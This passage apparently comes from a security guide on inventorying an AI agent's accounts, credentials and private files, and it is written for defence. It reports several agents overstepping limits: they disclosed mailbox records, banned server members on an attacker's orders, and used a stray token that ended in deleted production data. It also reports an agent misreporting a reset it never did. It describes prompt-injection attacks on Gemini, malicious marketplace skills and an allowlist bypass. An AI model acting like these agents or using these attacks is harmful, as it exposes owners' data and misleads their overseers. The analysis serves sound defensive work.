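In most of these cases, someone on Discord reached the mailbox through the agent. Most inventories would list the email and Discord accounts separately, so each account's entry should also name the other accounts through which it can be reached.

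Two further cases suggest more columns. In one, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" kept in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added a list of banned members. Ash removed people from the Discord server, including Shapira. OpenClaw's *Access control and routing* lists suspending, removing and banning members among the actions available on Discord, so an entry should record what the account can do on the service. In the other case, Shapira sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. Recording the mailbox's storage limit would make that risk visible.

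### The failed attempts and the study's limits

The agents also refused many requests. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast a malicious message to other agents. He hid instructions in encoded text and in an image, then tried fake configuration commands and more than 14 variations on tags that claimed special authority. The agent refused every time. Ash refused to forge an email from Shapira's address, however she presented the task. Jarvis had already disclosed Danny's bank details but refused to alter them in the stored emails, even when the researcher pointed out that it shared storage with the mail server.

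Two of these successes look weaker on inspection. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the story. But they checked it by messaging the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and a thief would have given the same reassuring answer. They also dismissed every other form of proof he offered, so an owner who really had lost the accounts could not have convinced them.

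In the other, Doug refused Shapira's request to move a file, while Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the request was part of a pattern, and Mira replied that it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry for this policy in Mira's memory files, so the policy may have ended with the conversation.

The researchers did not record every failed attempt, so the eleven case studies and five failures can't be used to calculate a success rate. Several researchers, for example, had tried to impersonate Wendler before one succeeded. The study aimed to show that such failures exist, which requires only one example. The researchers also mostly used different attacks on the two models, so the results don't show how the models compare. The agents that disclosed emails ran on Kimi, for instance, while only the agents on Claude received the story about the stolen accounts.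 Later models may refuse more of these requests, or different ones.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up also departed from OpenClaw's security advice. The project advises owners not to share one agent among people who distrust each other, but the researchers invited twenty people to attack the agents. The owners had also lifted the usual limits on tools. A defender of OpenClaw could fairly object that the researchers removed safeguards before testing the system.

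I think this objection works well against the cases in which strangers ran commands, but less well against the mailbox disclosures. OpenClaw's standard protections mostly control who can talk to the agent, and the researcher who got 124 records out of Ash was a colleague whom an owner might well have approved.

### Deciding who gets through

The simplest protection is to give the agent its own account. OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* suggests a separate phone number for WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, so that the owner's personal conversations stay private. The owner can also shut down the agent's account without losing their own. But Ash had its own email address, and its mailbox still filled up with other people's messages within days. A separate account also doesn't help much when the agent's job is to manage the owner's mail, as Jarvis's was. In that case, the owner can limit what the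 agent receives by forwarding only the kinds of mail it needs.

Pairing controls who can start a conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, an unknown sender receives an eight-character code that expires after an hour, and the gateway does not process the message until the owner approves the request. Each account can have at most three pending requests. Approval covers direct messages but not group chats.

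The code identifies a request but doesn't establish who made it. A stranger can write to the owner, "This is Anna, I have a new phone, here is my code," and the code will be valid. The owner needs to check with Anna some other way.

The "command owner" is the person who may change settings, restart the gateway and approve commands. If nobody has that role yet, approving a sender from the command line automatically gives it to them, while the control page makes this a separate choice. Someone who tests pairing with a friend's phone could therefore make the friend an administrator. The inventory should record the command owner separately from the people who can only chat.

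OpenClaw's list of channels that support pairing includes Discord, Slack and WhatsApp but not email, though add-ons can extend the list. The agents in the study fetched their mail with command-line tools, so an email from a stranger would reach the model as tool output, regardless of pairing.

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes one allowlist for direct messages and another for groups. On Discord, a setting that opens one channel to everybody overrides the server's narrower allowlist, so an inventory that copies only the server's allowlist would be wrong about that channel.

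A larger gap is that the list restricts who can make requests to the agent, but an approved sender's request can still include other people's text. If an approved colleague replies to a stranger's message and asks the agent to deal with it, the gateway passes on the quoted text by default. The `contextVisibility` setting can filter quotations, thread history and forwarded text by sender, but it does not sanitize web pages or attachments. OpenClaw can also restrict tools by sender, but it applies the limits of whoever made the request, so when the owner's request includes a stranger's text, the agent processes that text with access to the owner's tools.

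### Separate conversations and reliable identities

An agent that several people can message needs to keep their conversations separate. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session, which suits an owner who switches between a phone and a laptop. OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that if Alice and Bob both use the agent, Bob can see what Alice told it. Setting `session.dmScope` to `per-channel-peer` gives each sender a separate conversation on each channel, but all senders still share the agent's memory files. `openclaw security audit` recommends separating conversations when it detects several people messaging the agent.

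Keeping conversations separate can make an agent easier to deceive. In the impersonation case, Ash did not carry its suspicion of the researcher from the first channel into a new one, so the attacker could try again there. Similarly, before Ash gave away the 124 records, it had no memory in the private channel of the previous night's conversation, and the researcher pasted in his own copy. That copy seems to have been genuine, but an attacker could have changed it.

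An owner who wants to keep out a suspicious sender should therefore block that sender at the gateway. Relying on the model to ignore the sender is unreliable even within one conversation. In another case, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the server, and Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding. It still replied each time someone new addressed it, because it could not filter incoming messages.

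Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions so that the agent can recognise the owner. Ash could then have compared the sender's ID with the owner's in the second channel, but this still relies on the model to make the comparison. Having the gateway check the ID is better, provided it checks the right identifier.

OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how OpenClaw's gateway could match people on the Discord allowlist by display name in versions before 2026.5.7. Anyone with a Discord account could copy a name on the list and gain that person's access. Essentially the same trick worked on Ash, but here the flaw was in ordinary software rather than a model's judgment. Slack allowlists had the same flaw until version 2026.5.3, according to OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026). GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4*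 (2026) describes a third flaw, in which OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so two different names could match.

The remedy is to list user IDs. An owner should also record whether the Discord setting `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` is on.

A user ID still identifies an account rather than a person, so it does not help if someone steals the owner's phone. The owner needs a way to regain control without using the stolen account, such as logging in to the gateway's machine. The agent should not invent its own identity test. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes how a model can correctly state at first that it cannot verify who a user is, then devise some questions and afterwards treat the user's claim as established without any authenticated evidence.

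### CVE-2026-35621: the allowlist as an asset

All of this depends on nobody tampering with the allowlist. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.24 that let unauthorized people change the allowlist.

A program that connects to the gateway with the `operator.write` permission can send chat messages, but only one with `operator.admin` is supposed to change the settings, including the allowlists. If a program with only `operator.write` tried to edit the settings directly, the gateway refused.

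OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a way around this, step by step. The program sent a chat message containing the command `/allowlist add` and the name of a new sender. The gateway accepted the message, because the program was allowed to send messages, and marked it internally as coming from someone allowed to use commands. The code behind `/allowlist` relied on that mark and wrote the new sender into the settings file without checking whether the program had administrator permission. The developers had already added that check to two similar commands, `/config` and `/plugins`, but not to `/allowlist`.

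This flaw is a confused deputy problem that does not involve a language model. An attacker needed a working connection to the gateway to exploit it, so it mattered to owners who had deliberately given a program or colleague limited access and were relying on that limit.

OSV scores the flaw at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. That is fair for the allowlist itself, but a sender the owner never approved could do further damage by asking the agent for files or mail. An inventory should therefore give the allowlist its own row, listing the people and programs that can change it.

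The row also needs the right location, which depends on the version of OpenClaw. Older versions kept pairing approvals in files under `credentials/`. Newer ones keep them in the shared database, `state/openclaw.sqlite`. The old files can remain on disk after an upgrade, but newer versions do not read them, so deleting a former colleague from one has no effect. Other permitted senders are listed in `openclaw.json`, so removing someone means checking both that file and the database.

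### The five questions for channel accounts

1. Which property matters most? Integrity, for both halves of the asset: the right people should direct the agent, and only genuine messages should go out under its name. For a mailbox full of old correspondence, confidentiality comes close behind. Availability was the cheapest loss in the study, though a shop that takes orders over WhatsApp might disagree.

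2. Can a loss be undone? An owner can usually recover the account but not the messages. Wendler could reinstall Ash's email software, but he could not take back the 124 records or make the recipients of the false warning unread it. Limits on reading and sending have to apply before the agent acts.

3. Can access be withdrawn? A gateway can stop accepting a sender's messages, although dismissing a pairing request does not block the sender from asking again. With email, the owner cannot stop strangers from writing and can only keep the agent from reading what they send. Cutting off the agent itself means cancelling the token behind the account. Even then, people who know the address may go on trusting it.

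4. Who can alter the asset? The owner, programs with administrator permission, anyone who can edit OpenClaw's state folder, and the administrators of the email or chat service. The agent belongs on the list if its tools can reach the settings or the account software, as Ash's could, and so does anyone able to talk it into using them.

5. Does the agent need the account itself, or only the effect of using it? Usually the effect. An agent that answers booking enquiries has to read new enquiries and reply to them. It has no need to search last year's mail or remove members from a Discord server. A separate program could hold the login, hand over one thread at a time and send replies only to the person who wrote in. OpenClaw's own option to confine messages to one service is less help than it sounds: Ash read the mail with a tool and answered on Discord, in the conversation where the request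 had arrived. An assistant whose job is to search the owner's old mail does need the whole mailbox, and there the owner has to restrict who can ask it to search.

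## Credentials: malicious add-ons that collected stored keys

The strangers who reached Ash's mailbox had to go through Ash, so its owner could have stopped them by switching it off. Someone who copied the mailbox login could have read the mail from any computer, even with Ash shut down, until the login expired or somebody cancelled it.

A credential differs from the other assets in the inventory because a service generally accepts a key or token from whoever presents it. The original still works after it is copied, so the owner may not notice the theft. A thief who has the key can use the service directly, bypassing the allowlist, sandbox and approval prompts that sit between the agent and the service.

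### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw users get skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into metadata that helps the agent find it, instructions in ordinary language, and resources such as scripts. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, according to *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, an article from Auth0, which sells login and authorisation services.

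Koi, the security company that discovered the campaign, describes it in *ClawHavoc* (2026). Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* dates the first uploads to 27–29 January and the audit to 1–2 February, so the attackers uploaded the malicious skills in less than a week.

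The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and Google Workspace connectors. Some had names that a user might type by mistake instead of the name of ClawHub's own command-line tool. In the main campaign, the attackers kept the harmful program outside the skill and told users, under the heading "Prerequisites", to install it first. On Windows, it was a trojan that could record keystrokes, packed in a password-protected archive that automated scanners could not open. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which costs criminals $500 to $1,000 a month.

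According to Koi, Atomic Stealer takes passwords from the Mac's Keychain, data from seven browsers, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, Telegram sessions, SSH keys, command history and files from common folders. Few of these appear in OpenClaw's map of where it stores keys.

Auth0, by contrast, says nearly all the skills mainly targeted `~/.clawdbot/.env`, a plain-text file of OpenClaw keys in a folder named after an earlier version of the project. Koi shows only one skill, `rankaj`, reading that file. It posed as a weather tool, sent the contents to an outside address and was not part of the main campaign. The other malware could probably have taken the file too, since it ran on the same machine. But Koi's evidence points to a general theft of whatever the computer held, and Auth0 sells a replacement for the file it describes as the main target. An owner who relied on Auth0's account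 and cancelled only the keys in `.env` could leave a thief with working browser logins and SSH keys.

By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 11.9% to less than 8%. Auth0's figure of "roughly 20%" for a similar number of skills does not fit Koi's count. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a higher total, tied to 12 publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed carried malicious code. Researchers counted at different times and probably by different rules. These figures do not show how many people lost keys. Auth0 reports thousands of downloads for one skill, but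 in the main campaign a user also had to follow the false installation step.

### What the marketplace changed

OpenClaw's creator first added a way for users to report skills. On 9 February, Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* that ClawHub was now also sending skills to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service.

As OpenClaw explained, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the whole skill, and a language model reviews what the code and instructions would do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills every day in case they change.

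OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill could still direct an agent to do harm through ordinary-language instructions, which contain no virus to detect. ClawHavoc suggests another gap, because its main programs were on other websites, where the attackers could replace them without changing the skill. A reviewer might flag the instruction to download something, but a clean scan is little evidence of what the link will deliver later.

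Better screening also came too late for anyone who had already installed one of these skills, because removing a skill does not cancel the keys it took.

### Keys that leaked without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a leak that began with a routine code review. An AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. It had read whole configuration files across ten sessions, and the leaked secrets included production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant admitted the leak, but an owner should not rely on such an admission to decide which keys to replace, because Ash reported resetting an account it had not touched.

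The assistant seems to have been looking for a setting. Configuration files often hold both harmless settings and passwords, so an agent that opens one to find a port number also reads any passwords in it.

Roleke tested how readily this happens by planting realistic but fake secrets in six software projects and recording everything that coding agents sent to their model providers. When asked to look around and help set up the project, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run. The test was small, and the prompt practically encouraged the agents to open configuration files, but it is an ordinary request.

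A key sent to an AI provider may reach other people. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, its researchers sent AI services about two million prompts containing web addresses and credentials planted to detect any later use. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the Amazon cloud credentials. Dragos found signs that providers had been compromised and that companies that run models for others had accessed prompts without authorisation. The experiment shows that such leaks happen but does not measure how often.

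Agent software also copies credentials into the owner's files. When a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the command in a settings file, including any password it contains. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public code repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds that many were in shared settings, saved chats and git history, which preserves earlier versions of files. Deleting a password from the current file would not remove it from the history.

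Instruction files written for agents are another place to look for leaked credentials. Radware's *The New .env* examined repositories that had leaked a credential through such a file. In two-thirds of them, the credential appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so a search of the usual setup guides would have missed it.

An attacker can collect such copies long afterwards. Foma (2026) recounts an incident at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company it shared data with, and copied stored records of agent sessions. A few still contained credentials. The attacker used these to reach Cursor's internal systems and put a malicious version of the Claude Code extension in its marketplace, where up to 5,000 users could have received it over about eleven hours. Most of the records dated from 2025, which suggests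 that some keys still worked months after the sessions in which the agent had used them.

### Encryption and its limits

Encrypting a plain-text key file, like full-disk encryption, helps mainly against someone who steals the disk or a backup.

The agent has to decrypt a stored key to use it, and a malicious skill with the agent's privileges can usually do the same. Auth0 makes this argument about OpenClaw, and ClawHavoc supports it, because Atomic Stealer takes passwords from Keychain, which is an encrypted store. This is also a concern for Auth0's own command-line tool, which keeps credentials in the operating system's keyring, normally Keychain on a Mac.

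### Keeping the key away from the model

A stronger protection is a credential broker, a separate service that holds the key and attaches it to requests on the agent's behalf.

1. The agent asks the broker for an action, such as replying to a particular email.
2. The broker checks whether this agent may take that action.
3. The broker adds the key to the request and sends it to the mail service.
4. It returns the result to the agent without the key.

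This keeps the key out of the agent's replies, the session transcript and the model provider's systems. The broker should also remove keys from error messages and logs before saving them. Foma describes another agent, Hermes, which saved failed web requests for debugging without removing the login header. A later scan might find those keys, but they would already be on disk.

A broker leaves keys exposed to malware if it runs under the same operating-system account as the agent and stores them in files that account can read. Running the broker as a remote service, or at least under a separate account, is safer.

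Auth0's Token Vault follows this general design. It stores long-lived refresh tokens and exchanges them for access tokens with limited permissions. Its command-line tool can restrict each connection to certain web domains, so that a request using the Gmail connection can go only to Google's servers. The restriction applies only to requests made through the tool, so someone who copied a Gmail token out of it could still send the token directly to Google.

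### Lifetime and scope

A copied credential works only for the credential's lifetime and only for the actions its scope permits. Kaplan, writing for the access-management company Aembit, describes a case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working on a test system ran into a credential error and searched for another key. It found a token in an unrelated file, and the task ended with production data deleted. A token without permission to delete that data could not have caused the deletion.

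In this example, a consultant's agent needs to send one reply from a mailbox of 40,000 messages. A thief copies the agent's token at 09:00 on Monday and can download one message per second. The consultant discovers the theft at 17:00 on Friday, 104 hours later. The short-lived tokens in the table were issued at 08:55 on Monday.

| Token | Time before discovery or expiry | What the thief can read | What the thief can send |
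|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, full mailbox | 104 hours | All 40,000 messages, in about 11 hours | Anything, to anyone |
| 15 minutes, full mailbox | 10 minutes | Up to 600 messages | Anything, to anyone |
| 15 minutes, one reply | 10 minutes | Nothing | One reply, unless the agent has already sent it |

If expiry is the only limit on a stolen key, an attacker still has time to take the 600 most useful messages, perhaps starting with any that contain passwords. A narrow scope blocks access to the rest of the mailbox. The remaining danger is a false reply to one client, which could be expensive.

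Mail services often do not offer a token as narrow as the one in the last row, so the broker may have to enforce the limit itself. The broker will also need a longer-lived credential to obtain the short-lived tokens, and that credential needs the strictest protection. Malware that stays on the consultant's machine may be able to request a new token every time the old one expires.

Cancelling a key means telling the service to stop accepting it. Auth0 reports that keys deleted from OpenClaw's settings survived in backup files, and those copies can still work unless the owner has also cancelled the keys. After a theft like ClawHavoc, the owner should cancel and replace keys from a clean computer, since malware on the old one could collect the replacements.

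### Narrowing authority at each handover

Agents often pass work to other agents, and the easy way is to pass on the same key. *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga's proposal for checking agents' requests outside the model, instead limits each agent to actions that the previous agent could take and that its own role also allows.

Muruaga writes an agent's scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is:

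(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three sets can only shrink, and the set of prohibitions can only grow. Suppose the first agent may read and send items from a mailbox and an accounts folder. The second agent's role allows it to read and delete items in the accounts and payroll folders. After the handover, the second agent may only read items in the accounts folder.

Usage limits carry over too. If a session allows three irreversible actions and the first agent has used two, the second gets at most one. Muruaga proves that the resources available to agents cannot increase along the chain if the infrastructure keeps this running total. In 99 test scenarios, with chains of two to eight handovers, all gave the expected result.

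The system had already stopped all the AgentDojo data thefts described earlier, but the other results varied by type of attack. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, is a public set of test attacks.

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
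| AgentDojo: manipulating records or plans | 90.5% | 12.1% |

No data thefts succeeded, but that result depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. An attacker could also read a file in one session and send it in another, because the system starts a new history each session. All the benchmarks were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the additional attacks meant to defeat the system.

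Of the two figures given earlier for lost legitimate work, the larger is from tests where the system refused every action that needed approval, and the smaller is from tests where a simulated person approved those actions. With simulated approval, banking tasks lost 10 percentage points and travel tasks lost essentially none.

These controls apply only to requests that pass through Muruaga's gateway. If an agent holds the original key, a thief can copy it and use it directly with the service, where the narrowed scope doesn't apply. So the design needs either a broker that holds the key for the agent or credentials whose limits the service enforces.

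### An agent can misuse a key it never sees

The main objection to brokering is that an attacker may not need the key, as with the forged invoice mentioned earlier. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through sessions where the agent is already logged in.

The objection is correct, and Muruaga's 60.4% figure shows how much it matters. Those attacks each needed only one action, of a type the agent had permission to take, so stopping them requires checking the action's details, such as who will receive a payment. Malware can also give an agent instructions directly. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a script that looked for coding agents on an infected machine, turned off their permission prompts and told them to search for wallets and keys.

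Brokering still limits an attacker, because any misuse has to go through the broker, which can refuse it. The misuse also stops when the owner shuts off the agent's access. An attacker who has copied the key can keep using it from another country while the owner is asleep.

For the most dangerous actions, Muruaga's system requires an approval that works once, expires, and covers only one exact action, target and set of details. If the owner approves a payment of £400 to a printer, the agent cannot use that approval to pay £4,000 or pay someone else. The owner might still approve a forged invoice, but a reviewer can at least check the payment in the audit log against the record of the approval.

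### A record for each credential

In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid, recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority and actual behaviour. Effective authority means everything the account can do, which may be far more than its original job requires. The cases above suggest recording more detail about each key, as in these entries for an invented booking agent.

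| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier, without the secret | Mail credential 3 |
| Service and account | Hosted email, bookings mailbox |
| Responsible person and purpose | Office manager; answering enquiries |
| Who and what can use it | Booking agent, through the broker |
| Effective authority | Read, send and delete all mail |
| Limits added by the broker | New enquiries only; replies to the original sender |
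| Storage and known copies | Broker's database; nightly encrypted backup |
| Can the model or a skill read it? | No; checked 1 December |
| Issue date, expiry and renewal | 1 September; no fixed expiry; broker renews access tokens every 15 minutes |
| Last use | 4 December |
| Credentials or authority derived from it | 15-minute access tokens |
| How to cancel it, and when last tested | Email provider's security page; tested 1 December, access ended in 6 minutes |

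The two rows on authority need to be separate because the broker's limits don't apply to someone who steals the credential from it, so the thief can delete all the mail. The last-use date helps find unused agents that still have working keys.

The copies row will be the hardest to fill in. It should cover settings, backups, saved approvals, instruction files, git history and transcripts. The inventory must never contain the credentials themselves.

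A long list of copied keys may include few that still work. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for agent tools and verified 2,117 of them, about 9%, as valid. An owner should deal with the working keys first.

### The five questions for credentials

1. Which property matters most? Confidentiality. An owner can usually replace a lost key within minutes, but a stolen copy may work for months without anyone noticing. Integrity matters too, since an attacker who swaps in a key to their own storage account could receive the owner's backups.

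2. Can a loss be undone? The owner can issue a new key but cannot take back messages that a thief has read or money that has left the account. Backups may recover deleted data, provided the same key could not delete them too.

3. Can access be withdrawn? Usually, and more cleanly than with a leaked file, because the service can reject every copy at once. The owner has to know that the key exists and what the thief may have created with it. Some access tokens go on working until they expire, even after the owner has cancelled the refresh token.

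4. Who can alter the asset? The service that issued it, administrators of the account, and anyone who can edit the place where the agent looks for its keys. An agent with permission to create keys belongs on the list as well. It could make a second one that survives when the owner cancels the first.

5. Does the agent need the credential itself, or only the effect of using it? Almost always the effect. Even an agent debugging a failed login can often work with a test key, or ask another program whether the real one is valid. Some older tools accept a password only in a settings file. There the owner can give the agent a separate account with few permissions, and change its password when the job is done.

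## Private files: a risk assessment of Google's Gemini assistants

An owner can cancel a stolen key but can't undo the disclosure of a medical letter once a stranger has read it. The stranger will still know the diagnosis after a password change, and the patient can't replace their medical history.

A broker can't keep the letter away from the model either, because an agent has to read the letter to explain it. So the owner has to decide in advance what the agent can read and where it can send the contents.

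Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, assessed the risks to ordinary people who use Google's Gemini assistants for email, meetings and home appliances. They adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for cars. The adapted method identifies the user's assets, lists threats to them and scores each threat.

### From assets to threats

The researchers count anything that matters to the user's safety, security or privacy as an asset, and sort these assets into four groups:

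- personal data, such as emails, photos, contacts, files and calendar entries
- applications the assistant can control, such as a browser that could carry data out
- the user's "mode and mood", which covers their location, live image or voice, and state of mind
- devices, including the phone or laptop and any connected appliances

The list starts from a person, so it includes things that an inventory of machines would leave out. But it is too coarse for private files. The researchers later score the theft of emails as worse than the theft of calendar entries, so an owner needs at least a separate row for each.

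The risk assessment assumes an attacker with ordinary skills who knows the user's email address and can send the user a message or an invitation. It then describes 14 threats in five classes.

| Class | What the attacker's text does | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes one conversation | 3 | Gemini reads out abuse |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Leaves an instruction in saved memory | 1 | False information in later conversations |
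| Tool misuse | Misuses the service that held the text | 1 | Gemini deletes a calendar event |
| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different service | 3 | Gemini opens a window at home |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on an Android phone | 6 | The browser sends out email data |

Email theft belongs to the last class. The attacker put instructions in the subject line of an email. When the user asked Gemini about recent mail, the Gmail component passed that subject line to the central model. The model followed the instructions and built a web address containing the subject of another email. When the user later said "thanks", the model opened the address, and the attacker's server recorded it.

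Google had already barred Gemini's components from starting one another. But each component's output went to the central model, which could start any of them, so text from the mailbox could lead the central model to open the browser.

The demonstration extracted only one email subject line, and a similar demonstration using invitations extracted only the titles of six meetings. But a subject line such as "Your biopsy results" may be the most private part of a message.

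### Scoring email theft

To score impact, the researchers rate the damage to the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and keep the worst of the four ratings. For privacy, they rate finding out which town the user is in as moderate, stealing calendar events as severe, and stealing emails or passwords as critical. Email theft has a negligible effect in the other three areas, but its privacy rating makes the overall impact critical.

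They rate likelihood by scoring six factors from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks, and averaging the scores. The table applies their definitions to email theft. The last column shows their estimate for an assistant with the extra guardrails they propose.

| Factor | At the time of the study | With the proposed guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (laptop) | 1 (cluster of specialised processors) |
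| Expertise | 2 (computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level AI skills) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (user's email address) | 0 (how the guardrails work) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part in it | 2 (a routine question) | 2 (a routine question) |
| Average | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 7 ÷ 6 = 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as very likely. The lower bounds for likely, moderately likely and unlikely are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6.

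The researchers define risk as impact multiplied by likelihood. Since both scales end in words, they look up the product in a matrix.

| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
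| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Email theft is very likely and its impact is critical, so it is rated a critical risk. The guardrails make it unlikely, which lowers the risk to medium. The impact stays critical because the guardrails don't make a stolen email any less private.

"Very likely" here means that an attack is easy. The researchers had no figures on how often anyone tries one. The score also ignores differences between users. Someone whose calendar accepts invitations only from known senders is harder to reach through the calendar, but an attacker can still email them.

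### The results and Google's response

| Threats | Risk found | Estimate with guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Email theft, a self-spreading worm, opening windows, streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive content, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted events, an unwanted download | Medium | Very low |
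| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues rate ten of the 14 threats high or worse, which is 71%, although they give the figure as 73%. The evidence for the ratings varies. The researchers describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft, and for disinformation they rely on someone else's earlier demonstration.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In the statement printed with the paper, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed attacks working on their own accounts. Google nonetheless extended the use of confirmation prompts for risky operations, improved its detection of suspicious web addresses, and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks, with variations, and reported that the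 defences worked.

The lower scores in the table are the researchers' estimate for five guardrails of their own, not a measurement of Google's, though some overlap. One guardrail would run a request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user to confirm if the outcomes differed. That could catch an invitation that makes the assistant open a window. It would be less useful for a request like "do what Anna asks in her email", where the outcome is supposed to depend on the email.

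The estimate for email theft could also easily change. Its average of 1.17 is just under the limit of 1.2 for an unlikely attack. If an attacker needed three weeks to prepare instead of several months, the preparation score would rise to 1 and the average to 1.33. Email theft would then be rated moderately likely and high risk.

### Attacks found since

SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes another way to attack Gemini, found by SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works. The attackers' text arrived in notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Some of it was in a foreign language or inside links that Gemini processed but did not read aloud, so a driver listening to their messages would not have heard it. SafeBreach told Google about the attack in August 2025, the month the Gemini assessment came out, and Google fixed it in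 November by improving its classifiers. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack.

A second attack, reported in January 2026, exposed private data through the user's calendar. In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the security company Miggo explains how an invitation's description led Gemini to summarise the user's private meetings in a new calendar event that the attacker could read. Gemini gave the user a harmless answer. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Checking web addresses would not have prevented this, because the data never left the calendar.

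These two attacks suggest that an owner should expect more attack routes and limit what an attacker could reach through the next one. They don't show that Google's fixes for the original attacks failed.

According to GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (2026), Google will require agents in general to use a dedicated entry point for Gmail and Drive from February 2027. The entry point applies access permissions and rules against data loss, and a person has to confirm before an agent sends mail or changes who can see a file. Both actions can disclose information permanently, so they are sensible places for a check. However, confirmation doesn't reduce what the agent has already read, and a busy person may approve a message without noticing what is in it.

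### What the inventory has to record

The most effective limit is to give the agent no access to a folder or mailbox. An owner can do this by not connecting it or, in Google's business services, by encrypting files with a key that Google doesn't hold. CMOtech UK reports that this client-side encryption can block access by both agents and Google. Blocking access suits files the agent never needs, such as old tax returns. For other files, Google (2026) has introduced an "AI control center" where administrators manage agents' access to company data.

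Where the agent needs access, the inventory should record whether it can read, write or both. An agent with write access might change or delete a file, and the Miggo attack shows that it can also leak data. If it can write to a shared calendar or folder, it can disclose anything it has read to everyone who can open that calendar or folder, so the entry should list those people.

The next choice is between standing access and access for one task. Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks OpenClaw to reply to a single email. With standing access, the agent may also be able to reach the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, the calendar and local files. Access for one task would cover only that conversation and end once the reply was sent.

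These are possible entries for an invented surveyor who works alone.

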